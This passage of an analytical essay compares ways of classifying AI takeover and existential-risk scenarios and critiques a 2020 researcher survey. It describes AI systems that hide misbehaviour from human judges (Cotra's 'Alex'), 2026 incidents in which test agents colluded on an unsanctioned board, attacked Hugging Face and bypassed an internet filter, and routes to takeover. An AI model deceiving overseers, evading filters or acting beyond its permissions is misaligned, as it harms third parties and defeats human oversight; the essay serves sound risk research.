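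Some of Martin's other entries add conditions that are easy to miss in the original stories. In the Flash Economy, someone has to share or leak the breakthrough quickly, or one group would keep it and the outcome would be unipolar. The crisis in part 2 of *What failure looks like* weakens humanity's defences and gives separate AI systems an obvious moment to act together without agreeing on one beforehand. In Kokotajlo's story, the winning system has to be extremely capable to defeat other advanced AI systems as well as people.

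### Hackable until it isn't

Martin argued that in a slow takeoff, outcomes are better when alignment is either very easy or very hard to fix than when the difficulty is somewhere in between.

If alignment is hackable all the way, people can keep correcting their systems until they have safe advanced AI. If it isn't hackable at all, accidents continue whatever anyone tries, and Martin hoped the accidents would frighten people into slowing down until they had a real solution. The dangerous case, which Martin called "hackable until it isn't", is in between, where fixes work on weaker systems but fail on stronger ones. Each successful fix makes people more confident, so they deploy more systems and give them more important decisions. By the time the fixes stop working, the systems are powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

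In an earlier post, he and Clarke argued that when alignment is hard to fix, competent early repairs postpone the problem until the systems are more powerful, which also gives inner misalignment more time to develop. A less competent response might produce a series of worsening disasters, which could at least lead to an international moratorium.

The argument is weakest at the unfixable end of the U, because that end is safe only if people stop deploying AI. For part 2 of *What failure looks like*, Martin rated hackability as low and described an escalating series of disasters during which companies keep deploying AI because competitive pressure is strong. By his own account, low hackability can end in catastrophe. The U shape holds only if competitive pressure is weak enough for people to act on warnings. Otherwise, making alignment harder to fix just makes the outcome worse. There may also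 be no warnings if the systems hide their goals from the start.

For outer misalignment, Martin thought the world was heading for the middle of the U unless someone found better techniques. The best workable approach he knew of was to train systems to make the world look good to human judges, with AI helping the judges. That could work for a long time before it failed. He was less sure about inner misalignment, because nobody knew how common it would be or how capable a system had to be to fake good behaviour.

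Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* gives a more detailed account of how fixes could produce false confidence. In it, Ajeya Cotra imagines an AI system called Alex that understands how its developers train it. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so they sometimes reward deceit more than honesty. While humans are in control, Alex gets the highest reward by appearing safe at all times and secretly manipulating people when this increases its reward. Penalising the bad behaviour that people notice may therefore teach Alex to avoid being noticed. The argument depends on Alex understanding its situation well, and a less capable system might learn to stop the bad behaviour instead of hiding it.

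Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, takes nearly the opposite view in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *nicholas decker in hell*. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix one small problem after another without a grand theory of why planes crash. He doubts that a pause for alignment research would help, because he expects researchers to find nothing deep without working on the systems themselves. If he is right, alignment is completely hackable. But Cotra's argument is about systems that might behave better when they detect an inspection, which aeroplanes don't do.

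*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* grants that developers would probably succeed if they only had to train away easily detected misbehaviour, a task it compares in difficulty to inventing the steam engine. But it argues that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that researchers have seen little evidence to rule this out. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* proposes a scale on which the harder alignment is, the harder it is to verify that a system is aligned. This would make the middle of Martin's U hard to recognise from inside, since a fix that has worked so far looks much the same whether or not it will work on the next system.

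### Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels

Martin used two analogies to ask whether competitive pressure could be strong enough to keep people deploying AI after serious accidents. The analogy to nuclear weapons suggests that it couldn't, because governments were far more careful with them. He thought deployment after a series of worsening warning shots would resemble an alternate history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where the weapons offered a temporary advantage, and annihilated each other in the 1950s.

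In a comment, Martin cited as further support an argument by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. If a nuclear war would kill everyone, most histories that come close to having one leave no survivors. Survivors should therefore find few near misses from the years when arsenals were largest. But Sandberg said the record shows roughly the opposite, which he found "weirdly reassuring". Martin concluded that something had been pushing events away from the worst outcomes.

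The analogy works only under conditions that AI may not meet. According to Martin, a smaller version of the disaster must already have happened, the harm must follow soon after the bad decision, and people must be sure in advance that deployment would be catastrophic. Carlsmith pointed out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would try to defeat the people containing it. Deploying AI is also much more profitable than using a nuclear weapon.

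An analogy with fossil fuels supports the opposite conclusion. Expecting everyone to avoid shortcuts with AI is like expecting the entire world to have stopped industrialising and burning more fuel when the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. The analogy fits best if AI brings profits early and damage late, and if the damage falls on society as a whole. It fits less well if accidents quickly hurt the companies that caused them, or if the public turns against AI for another reason, such as unemployment. Even then, a company that suffers from its own accidents has a reason to fix the particular fault but not necessarily to stop deploying AI, and this could lead straight to the middle of the U.

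### The warning shots of 2026

Events in 2026 gave some direct evidence of how a developer responds to warnings. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

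OpenAI then paused deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). These delays would not be expected from competitive pressure alone. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

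On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

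The pauses show that a leading company may accept delays after a warning shot, even when no law requires it. They are weaker evidence that the whole industry would stop. The August pause was short, a release followed it, and less than three weeks later another agent got past a different barrier. OpenAI also took a week after the attack to identify its own agents, and people can't fix misbehaviour until they notice it. None of this establishes how hackable alignment is, because a better filter may keep an agent off the internet without changing what the agent is trying to do.

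In a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten discussion of a sandbox escape, one commenter argued that a perfect sandbox, or sealed test environment, is possible in principle, although people keep making mistakes building one. The commenter did not think stronger sandboxes were the main lesson, because AI systems often need full internet access to be fully useful. This is an ordinary form of competitive pressure, and it can come from customers even without a race between companies.

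### How large a lead is enough

Martin also found opposed intuitions about the capabilities a takeover requires. On the economic view, a project needs a substantial share of some decisive resource, perhaps world GDP or the computing power available for AI. A single project could reach that share only through an enormous concentration of resources or a sudden jump in ability. On this view, a unipolar takeover looks unlikely in a slow takeoff, and the brain-in-a-box scenario depends almost entirely on the sudden jump.

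The historical view is that people have seized great power after starting with very little. In 1920, Hitler controlled a tiny share of the world's wealth. Twenty years later he had what Martin, borrowing a term from Kaj Sotala, called a "major strategic advantage". This is less than the ability to defeat everyone, but Hitler's actions led to the deaths of more than ten million people. The example shows that initial wealth is a poor guide to eventual power, but not that a small lead is enough to control the world. Hitler went on to lose to a coalition with far greater resources, which is roughly what one would expect on the economic view.

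Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the conquistadors to make a similar case. Small Spanish and Portuguese forces with modest advantages in technology and experience gained control of large regions within a few years. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes the simple model that these cases are meant to refute. In that model, an AI system starts in a laboratory with almost no money, so it needs god-like intelligence to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

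Critics replied that European diseases had devastated the Americas and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in Asia. In the Americas, he claimed, the chaos and losses caused by disease could not have reduced the defenders' strength by more than about 90 per cent. The objection about allies is weaker, because Cortés and Pizarro did not start with the large armies that won, and an AI system might recruit people too.

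The conquistadors are still weak evidence for a takeover of the whole world. They conquered only regions and had support from their home countries. They are also famous because they won, so a fair comparison would count the small expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo himself warned that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI. Martin was left with a wide range for the lead one system would need, from being slightly more capable than its rivals to controlling a substantial share of the world's resources.

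### Four new scenarios

Martin then varied these characteristics to produce new scenarios. The simplest is a takeover by narrow AI. He set the required capabilities very low, so that one system with a single good trick, such as exceptional manipulation or a particular deadly technology, can subvert everyone else. This scenario no longer requires a huge concentration of research, but it does require a weakness in society that a narrow system can exploit. In a comment, Martin said he expected something less clear-cut, with a somewhat smaller research effort and a somewhat more serious weakness. He also suspected that techniques such as persuasion have hard limits.

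Compounding Disasters builds on Clarke and Martin's worry that early accidents might weaken society instead of serving as useful warnings. AI systems eventually take over a society too damaged to resist, so they can be less capable than those in either part 2 of *What failure looks like* or Christiano's 2021 story. Martin wrote that he produced this scenario by combining very strong competitive pressure, very incompetent decisions and very low hackability. But at the end of the description he said that alignment might be *easily* hackable, though nobody would attempt the fixes because of the damage already done. If the same story works with hackability very low or very high, it depends little on hackability.

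Automated War begins with AI systems that pursue their operators' goals well. Countries give them control of drones, factories and surveillance. The systems are bad at predicting one another and at judging their chances of winning, which leads to arms races and then to destructive wars they committed to in advance. In the Failed Production Web, the automated companies constantly try to defraud one another, and their disputes become a physical war that kills humans as a side effect. As with Critch's flash war, neither scenario is clearly an AI takeover in Clarke and Martin's sense.

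The narrow-AI story is the best evidence that the scheme helps generate new scenarios. Changing one characteristic filled a gap that Clarke and Martin had pointed out in their collection and produced a specific new assumption to test. The scheme contributed less to the two war stories, because they depend on how AI systems interact, which is not one of Martin's four characteristics.

The scheme rules out some combinations of characteristics, since a slow takeover is hard to explain if pressure is weak, decisions are good, the systems are not very capable and alignment is easy to fix. But even with only three levels for each characteristic there would be 81 combinations, and Martin gave no way to tell which of the rest are likely. He also gave no probabilities for his new scenarios. *gpt 2030 and catastrophic drives four vignettes* does give them for its own four scenarios, which include a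 cyberattack that goes wrong and terrorists who create a biological weapon. It puts the probability that "something like" each one is possible at between 3 and 20 per cent. The estimates are rough and the claim is loosely worded, but critics can at least dispute the figures.

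## Other ways to divide the same risks

Clarke and Martin sorted takeover stories by speed, number of systems and goals. Other researchers have divided mostly the same risks by the route an AI system takes to power, by how people come to deploy it, by the technical fault behind its behaviour, or by how gradually things go wrong. To compare these schemes, it helps to ask whether their classes overlap, whether they cover the whole subject, whether two readers would put the same story in the same class, and whether knowing the class would change what anyone did.

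### What the four questions catch

Overlap between classes causes the most trouble when people assign probabilities to them. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm.

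The researchers warned readers not to combine those 18 figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The figures add up to more than 180 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would turn catastrophic would be 85 per cent or more. But a single cyberattack during an arms race might count under many of the headings, and if nearly all the risk came from such events, the true chance could be only slightly above 10 per cent.

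In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and Jacob Tsimerman use a decision tree to sort events that kill all or almost all humans, and they tell readers to put each scenario in the first class it matches. This rule prevents overlap, but it puts borderline cases in the earlier classes, so asking the questions in a different order would change how many scenarios fall in each class. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead describes each risk on several scales and traces its steps from cause to harm. This approach keeps more detail, but anyone who needs a short list of survey options still has to group the risks into categories.

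Clarke and Martin limited themselves to takeovers, so their table reasonably leaves out a war fought by people with AI weapons. It would mislead readers who took it as a list of every existential risk from AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* starts from human decisions instead, and four of its categories don't require an AI system with goals of its own. Two of these are unusually destructive wars and stable, expansionist totalitarianism. Another is "decay", in which structural failures make extinction much more likely without a single war or takeover. The fourth is "non-anthropocentric disasters", which are futures much worse than they could have been even though no totalitarian regime takes over.

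One can test whether readers agree by having two people classify the same stories independently and comparing their answers. The comparison has to allow for chance. If nine stories in ten belong to one class, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree 82 per cent of the time. Agreement also depends on definitions. *Paths to failure* (O'Connell, Ishan, von Wendt and colleagues, 2023), a map of scenarios from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, counts any number of AI systems as one if they all pursue the same goal. Under that definition, a takeover by a million identical copies is unipolar, but a reader who counts machines would call it multipolar.

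### Routes and chains

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) predates all the stories in Clarke and Martin's collection except the one about a single superintelligence. Sotala broke a catastrophe into parts and listed alternatives for each. An AI system might gain power by improving itself rapidly, alongside other systems, or because people gradually hand over responsibility. It might escape, or someone might release it for profit or out of desperation. It might then rely on cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulation. "Disjunctive" means that any one route is enough, so blocking one doesn't remove the danger.

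These routes overlap, since a system can persuade someone to release it and then use the same skill against everyone else. The overlap is harmless in a checklist for finding gaps in defences, but it would be a serious flaw in a survey that asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among the routes.

Carlsmith's 2021 report has the opposite structure, with six premises that must all hold by 2070. In outline:

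1. People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that plan, act on their plans and understand their strategic position.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good.
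6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigned these probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Their product is about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The format can push an estimate up or down, because adding a premise to a chain can only lower the product and adding a route to a list can only raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Five independent routes at 5 per cent each give about 23 per cent. Someone with consistent beliefs should reach the same total either way. In practice, people can easily put Carlsmith's fifth premise too low by forgetting that it includes every possible route to disempowerment, or put the total for Sotala's routes too high by forgetting that they share causes.

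The two formats also make it hard to compare sources. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* matches claims from Carlsmith's report, Clarke and Martin's classification and several other works, and cautions that some are steps in an argument while others are items in a list of problems. A step has to be true in every story the argument covers, but an item can be false without affecting the rest of the list. Matching the claims is therefore useful for finding related passages but unreliable for comparing probabilities.

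*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduced the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It classified the futures in which humanity survives by which premise fails. The first fails if scientific barriers or a ban keep AI from becoming that powerful. The second fails if powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

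This division helps people decide what to work on, since relying on a ban requires political work and relying on detection requires work on monitoring. It doesn't help distinguish takeover stories from one another, because both premises are true in every story that ends in extinction. Carlsmith's longer chain of premises at least separates a world where people have little reason to deploy risky systems from one where alignment is easy.

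The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which Clarke and Martin both worked on, began publishing its model in 2021. The model combines branches with chains in a network. Its boxes are disputed claims, such as the claim that AI progress will include a sudden jump, and its arrows show which claims should affect belief in others. In this network, a jump can affect both how far one project gets ahead and how much time people have to correct mistakes. A table with separate columns for speed and number of systems can't show these connections.

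The drawback is that a network requires many judgements. A yes-or-no claim that depends on five others requires 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and it seems doubtful that anyone has a separate opinion about each one.

### How people come to lose control

Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), known as ARCHES, examines how people come to deploy a system they can't stop. Critch and Krueger called AI "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way humanity could not stop. They distinguished five ways misaligned prepotent AI might be deployed. Several uncoordinated groups might create it between them. A single team might fail to recognise that its system is prepotent, or recognise that but miss the misalignment. A team that recognises both might still release the system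 involuntarily, for example through an accident or theft, or release it on purpose.

These classes matter in practice because better testing helps a team that doesn't know what it has built, but won't stop one that knows and goes ahead anyway. Two readers may still disagree about which class a story belongs in, because that depends on what the developers believed, and most of the 2021 stories leave that out.

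ARCHES also divides the risks by how many people give instructions and how many AI systems receive them. When one person instructs one system, the main problem is getting the system to understand that person. Many people sharing many systems must also settle whose wishes count and how the systems treat one another. Clarke and Martin counted only the AI systems, so their table does not distinguish a system that serves a single owner from one that serves a whole country.

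*Paths to failure*, by O'Connell and his colleagues, classifies scenarios by the number of systems and by whether AI acts on its own or as part of a "man-machine system", such as a company or state that uses AI to pursue a goal. The humans in such a system can supply the planning that the AI lacks. If one company or state pulls far ahead, it may lock in its own values, even if the AI does exactly as it is told. The map also includes a path for accidents, such as a hacking attack that destroys far more of the world's networks than anyone intended.

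The group also argued that three of its four combinations are unstable and that the world will drift towards the fourth, a single misaligned AI. The leaders of a dominant company would rely on their AI until they became figureheads. Rival AI systems would not share power for long, because the most intelligent could acquire any skill the others had and would gain nothing by cooperating. If this is right, classifying scenarios by the number of AI systems separates stages of a scenario more than different kinds of scenario.

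The argument depends heavily, though, on the assumptions that intelligence can grow more or less without limit and that it will grow at different speeds in different systems. Even a party that is better at everything can also gain from trading with a weaker one when fighting would bring heavy losses. The authors called the map preliminary and very likely incomplete.

### Technical faults and gradual damage

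In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorted published accounts of AI risk by technical cause and path to harm. Their two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, correspond roughly to outer and inner misalignment. Their two paths to harm are misaligned power-seeking and the interaction of many systems.

Their *Threat Model Literature Review* lists Carlsmith's report under both technical causes, with power-seeking as the path. This fits the report better than the single scenario Clarke and Martin first assigned it to. The reviewers said they judged each account by how well it helped them think up and rank alignment research projects, and that readers shouldn't take the result as an overall verdict. Putting the technical fault first makes sense for that purpose, but it would be little help to a regulator deciding which companies to watch.

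Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) divides the risks by how the disaster unfolds. A decisive risk is an overt takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions weaken economic and political structures until they pass a critical threshold. Martin's 2021 scenario, Compounding Disasters, has a similar mechanism. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, presents a "polycrisis" model, in which several crises interact, alongside the usual one about power-seeking AI. He regards his work and Kasirzadeh's as complementary because they use different framings and evidence.

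Kasirzadeh's division between decisive and accumulative risks differs from the one between fast and slow takeoff. Kokotajlo's soft takeoff is slow but can end in a decisive seizure of power. Part 2 of *What failure looks like* fits both types, because influence-seeking systems spread for years, which is accumulative, and then a crisis lets them take over, which is decisive. How a reader classifies it will probably depend on which stage they focus on.

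The 2025 International AI Safety Report, whose lead author was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a related distinction between passive and active loss of control. In the passive type, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competition or because they trust the systems, and the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. In the active type, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, whether or not anyone designed them to.

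Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) used this division to limit *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* to active, unintended loss of control by power-seeking systems, which they thought was the most severe kind and the hardest to reverse. They rated 19 studies of eight properties, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. Three authors scored each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote, a procedure that researchers who classify scenarios could also use.

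They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so they predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The conclusion also does not apply to the passive branch, which would need other evidence, such as how often managers overrule an AI system's advice and whether they could still do the work without it.

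Uuk and colleagues also describe a scheme by Stix and others that grades loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to interrupt. The scheme calls loss of control "deviation" when it is mild and easy to interrupt, "bounded" when it is severe but easy to interrupt, and "strict" when it is severe and hard to interrupt. It has no name for loss of control that is mild but hard to interrupt. Much of part 1 of *What failure looks like* fits that description, since people are getting richer but have already lost the ability to change course.

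### Ninety-five scenarios in eight families

A more recent review, AIxrisks, tried to collect the scenarios systematically. In RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, a news report on the review, the researchers are said to have checked 3,184 documents and kept 58 that describe at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia. They found 95 scenarios and sorted them into eight families in three groups:

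- AI gains control of the future, through one uncontrolled system, several independent systems, a coordinated group of systems, or a gradual handover by people.
- A few people gain power, through AI-supported totalitarianism or through inequality as workers lose their jobs.
- AI makes people more destructive, through dangerous inventions or automated war.

The report's figures for the groups can't all be right. It gives them 60, 1 and 3 scenarios, which add up to 64, not 95. Overlap wouldn't explain the difference, because counting a scenario twice would raise the total. The second group also has two families, which a single scenario can't fill. The overall figures may still be correct, but the group counts are not usable. Even accurate counts would show what people had written about, not what is likely, and the researchers warned against reading them as probabilities.

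*Solving the Right Problem*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, describes a project that is probably AIxrisks. The project looks for documents that develop an account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or a scheme for classifying such accounts, and leaves out those that only cite other people's. It searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, an online forum for alignment researchers, and accepts blog posts.

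Coverage depends heavily on where researchers search. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found a fragmented discussion with many bold, poorly supported claims. A search limited to peer-reviewed papers would miss nearly all of the seven stories that Clarke and Martin sorted. The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader, containing more than 1,700 risks, most of them not existential, from 74 earlier frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the repository sorts every risk twice, by its cause and by its subject. Users therefore don't have to decide which of the two matters more.

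*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the risks by outcome into literal extinction, the loss of civilisation's capacities, and the loss of human agency. This would help someone planning for recovery, since people survive in only some of these outcomes. But part 1 of *What failure looks like* has no fixed place in such a scheme, because Christiano left open whether humanity survives.

### The Production Web in four schemes

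The table gives a plausible place for Critch's Production Web, the story of automated companies that outgrow human control, in four of the schemes.

| Scheme | Place of the Production Web | Easier to see | Harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHES | Uncoordinated development; many people, many systems | No company builds the whole danger by itself | What goes wrong inside each system |
| Carlsmith's chain | All six premises hold, if the systems seek power | The incentives to deploy | Harm from interactions among fairly well-aligned systems |
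| DeepMind's causes and paths | Specification gaming, then interaction of many systems | The training fault and the collective harm | Why company boards stop checking |
| International AI Safety Report | Passive at first, active by the end | The period when people give up decisions | How handing over decisions leads to open resistance |

The scheme in ARCHES fits the story best, and the story is almost an illustration of its class for uncoordinated development. This is weak evidence for the scheme, because Critch helped to write both ARCHES and the story.

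Whether Carlsmith's chain of six premises covers the story depends on how the story is read. If it is about a failure of bargaining, as Critch later explained, the third and fourth premises could be false, since nobody has trouble building aligned systems and no individual system seeks power against its owners' wishes, yet everyone still dies. Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises would then leave this risk out of the total. If the automated companies seek power for themselves, as the well-defended factories at the end suggest, the chain covers the story.

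The same uncertainty affects how the story is classified under the DeepMind scheme. If the misalignment is inner, the technical cause is goal misgeneralisation. If the problem is the bargaining, there may be no technical cause. An alignment team choosing projects from the list could then reasonably skip the story, though a group working on agreements between companies would put it near the top.

The story is hard to classify under the Safety Report's division because it changes class halfway through. The loss of control is passive while managers hand over decisions and becomes active once the factories can defend themselves. Most of the opportunities to prevent the disaster come in the passive part, which Uuk and colleagues left out of their assessment.

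Readers using the eight AIxrisks families would face a similar choice between several independent systems and a gradual handover by people. They would probably agree on the broader group, since both families fall under AI gaining control of the future. But that group also includes the single superintelligence, and an agreement between manufacturing companies would do little to prevent that scenario.

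## Turning scenarios into survey options in August 2020

To find out which scenarios researchers considered likely, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had to shorten each one to a few lines that people could read and estimate the likelihood of. Clarke and Martin's classification did not exist yet, so the three had no agreed set of variables to build the questions from. Their 2021 post, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, summarizes the results but does not include the full data.

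### The sample and the question

They invited 135 researchers and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56 per cent. Some of the 135 worked independently. The others worked at organisations that included:

- the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which study threats to humanity as a whole;
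- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Mila, which do technical research;
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Partnership on AI, which work on policy and industry practice;
- AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the funder Open Philanthropy.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that these respondents already worked on AI safety and governance, whereas earlier surveys had polled AI experts more generally.

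Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then give a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios". This separated the type of catastrophe from its overall likelihood. For example, a respondent who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and one who put it at 40 per cent could both assign war a probability of 25 per cent, although this implies a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic war for the first and a 10 per cent chance for the second.

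### The five options

The authors chose scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions. The table paraphrases the descriptions on the form.

| Option | What happens | What the wording excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world completely, and the future contains very little of what people value | No stated exclusion |
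| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Training accidentally produces several AI systems that seek influence. Once capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | No stated exclusion |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future | Cases where "Superintelligence" or part 2 also happens |
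| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of AI-enabled or nuclear weapons | Catastrophes that would have happened without the developments in AI |
| Misuse | One or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI | Misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI |

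For war and misuse, the form referred respondents to longer discussions by Dafoe (2018) and Karnofsky (2016).

The exclusions were meant to stop respondents from counting one catastrophe twice, but they don't always separate the options. Suppose a border war breaks out for reasons unrelated to AI, and one side ends civilisation with an AI-enabled weapon. The war option fits because AI made the war catastrophic. The misuse option also fits because its exclusion, read literally, only covers wars that AI helped to start. Part 2 of *What failure looks like* raises a similar problem, since the AI systems may take over during a war. The form distinguishes this option from the war option by the immediate cause of the catastrophe, but if the fighting and the failing AI systems make each other worse, it isn't obvious which one is the immediate cause.

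The description of Part 1 specifies only that humanity loses "some" influence, while an existential catastrophe requires a drastic loss. Respondents had to work out for themselves how much influence humanity loses in this scenario.

In a comment on the post, Schuett acknowledged that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive and said that people should treat the results only as an indication of what researchers find plausible. The authors also regretted the label "Superintelligence", because respondents who relied on the title could have included other scenarios from Bostrom's book. They said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, but they thought the main findings held despite its flaws.

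### The one-hour rule

The survey asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. An hour is a low threshold for such a serious question, but the rule probably removed some guesses made up on the spot.

The rule also means that different groups may have answered different questions. Nearly everyone in the field knew the single-superintelligence scenario, while *What failure looks like* was about seventeen months old. The people who had spent an hour on part 1 may have done so because they found it convincing, in which case the rule would raise its average.

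*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar filter in the MIT FutureTech survey of 272 experts. Participants identified their areas of expertise and rated only those, except when they gave their overall level of concern. Skipping an item causes fewer problems in that survey because the experts estimated the harm from each risk separately. In the 2020 survey, respondents had to divide 100 per cent among the scenarios. A respondent who skipped misuse still had to decide whether the other answers should add up to 100 or leave room for it, and an analyst can't always tell from the answers alone which they chose.

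### A nuclear war that AI could have prevented

The form defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. It listed three kinds of case. AI might cause the catastrophe directly. It might be a risk factor without which no catastrophe would have happened. Or humanity might survive but use AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

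One commenter noticed that the definition also covers catastrophes that involve no AI. Suppose nobody has built artificial general intelligence by 2050, and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. If an aligned system would have prevented the war, the catastrophe counts as "due to AI" because different decisions about AI would have avoided it.

One author replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Schuett called the criticism justified. He guessed that few participants had thought of these cases and that the results were not distorted much, but admitted that it was hard to tell. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases.

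Another commenter objected to the definition itself because it combines the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. These risks call for opposite responses, so nobody could use an answer that mixes them to decide whether to fund AI research or try to stop it. The author who replied defended the combination because in both cases humanity could have avoided disaster by choosing differently. The author added that the survey was meant to find out what respondents thought would go wrong, not what they thought anyone should do about it.

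That defence is reasonable as far as the purpose goes, but the ambiguity also affects the numbers. The preventable nuclear war belongs under "other scenarios", because the war option requires developments in AI to have made the war worse. A respondent might give "Superintelligence" 20 per cent while thinking only of catastrophes that involve AI. If they then decide that a quarter of all the catastrophes covered by the definition come from having too little AI, the 20 per cent has to fall to 15, even though their view of superintelligence hasn't changed. "Other scenarios" had the highest median answer, and nobody can say how much of it came from this reading.

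### One answer, several possible reasons

Even respondents who understood every definition as intended could not express some fairly basic opinions. The "Superintelligence" option, for example, combines a rapid rise in capabilities, a single system and hostile goals, so a low answer shows that the respondent doubts at least one of these, but not which.

Take two invented respondents, Ana and Ben. Both assume, as the form requires, that a catastrophe due to AI has happened.

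| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities rose suddenly | 80% | 25% |
| One system took over, given a sudden rise | 25% | 80% |
| That system had hostile goals, given both | 50% | 50% |
| Answer for "Superintelligence" (the product) | 10% | 10% |

Ana expects a sudden jump but thinks several developers would make it at about the same time. Ben doesn't expect a jump but thinks one would probably leave a single system in charge. They disagree about almost everything that matters for planning, but the survey would record them as agreeing. A third respondent could reach about the same figure by giving 80 per cent each to the jump and the single system but only 16 per cent to hostile goals, because they expect the system to obey a dangerous owner.

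The rest of the form might not distinguish Ana's view from Ben's either. The description of part 2 of *What failure looks like* refers to several influence-seeking systems but not to speed. Ana and Ben could both put 50 per cent on that option because they expect many systems, even though Ana expects a sudden jump first and Ben expects no jump.

The researchers ran into this problem when interpreting one of their results. Most respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. The researchers noted that these people might have come to doubt a fast takeoff, or just decided that some other scenario would happen first.

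### Asking about each part separately

The obvious remedy is to ask separately about speed, the number of systems and their goals. Ana and Ben would then give different answers.

But separate answers don't show how likely the combination is. If someone gives a fast takeoff 45 per cent and a single dominant system 38 per cent, the chance of both could be anywhere from zero, if a single system emerges only from a slow takeoff, to 38 per cent, if it emerges only from a fast one. Multiplying the two gives 17 per cent, but this assumes that speed has no effect on how many systems take over, and most people who write about takeoff think it does. With the bundled question, respondents can at least account for such connections themselves.

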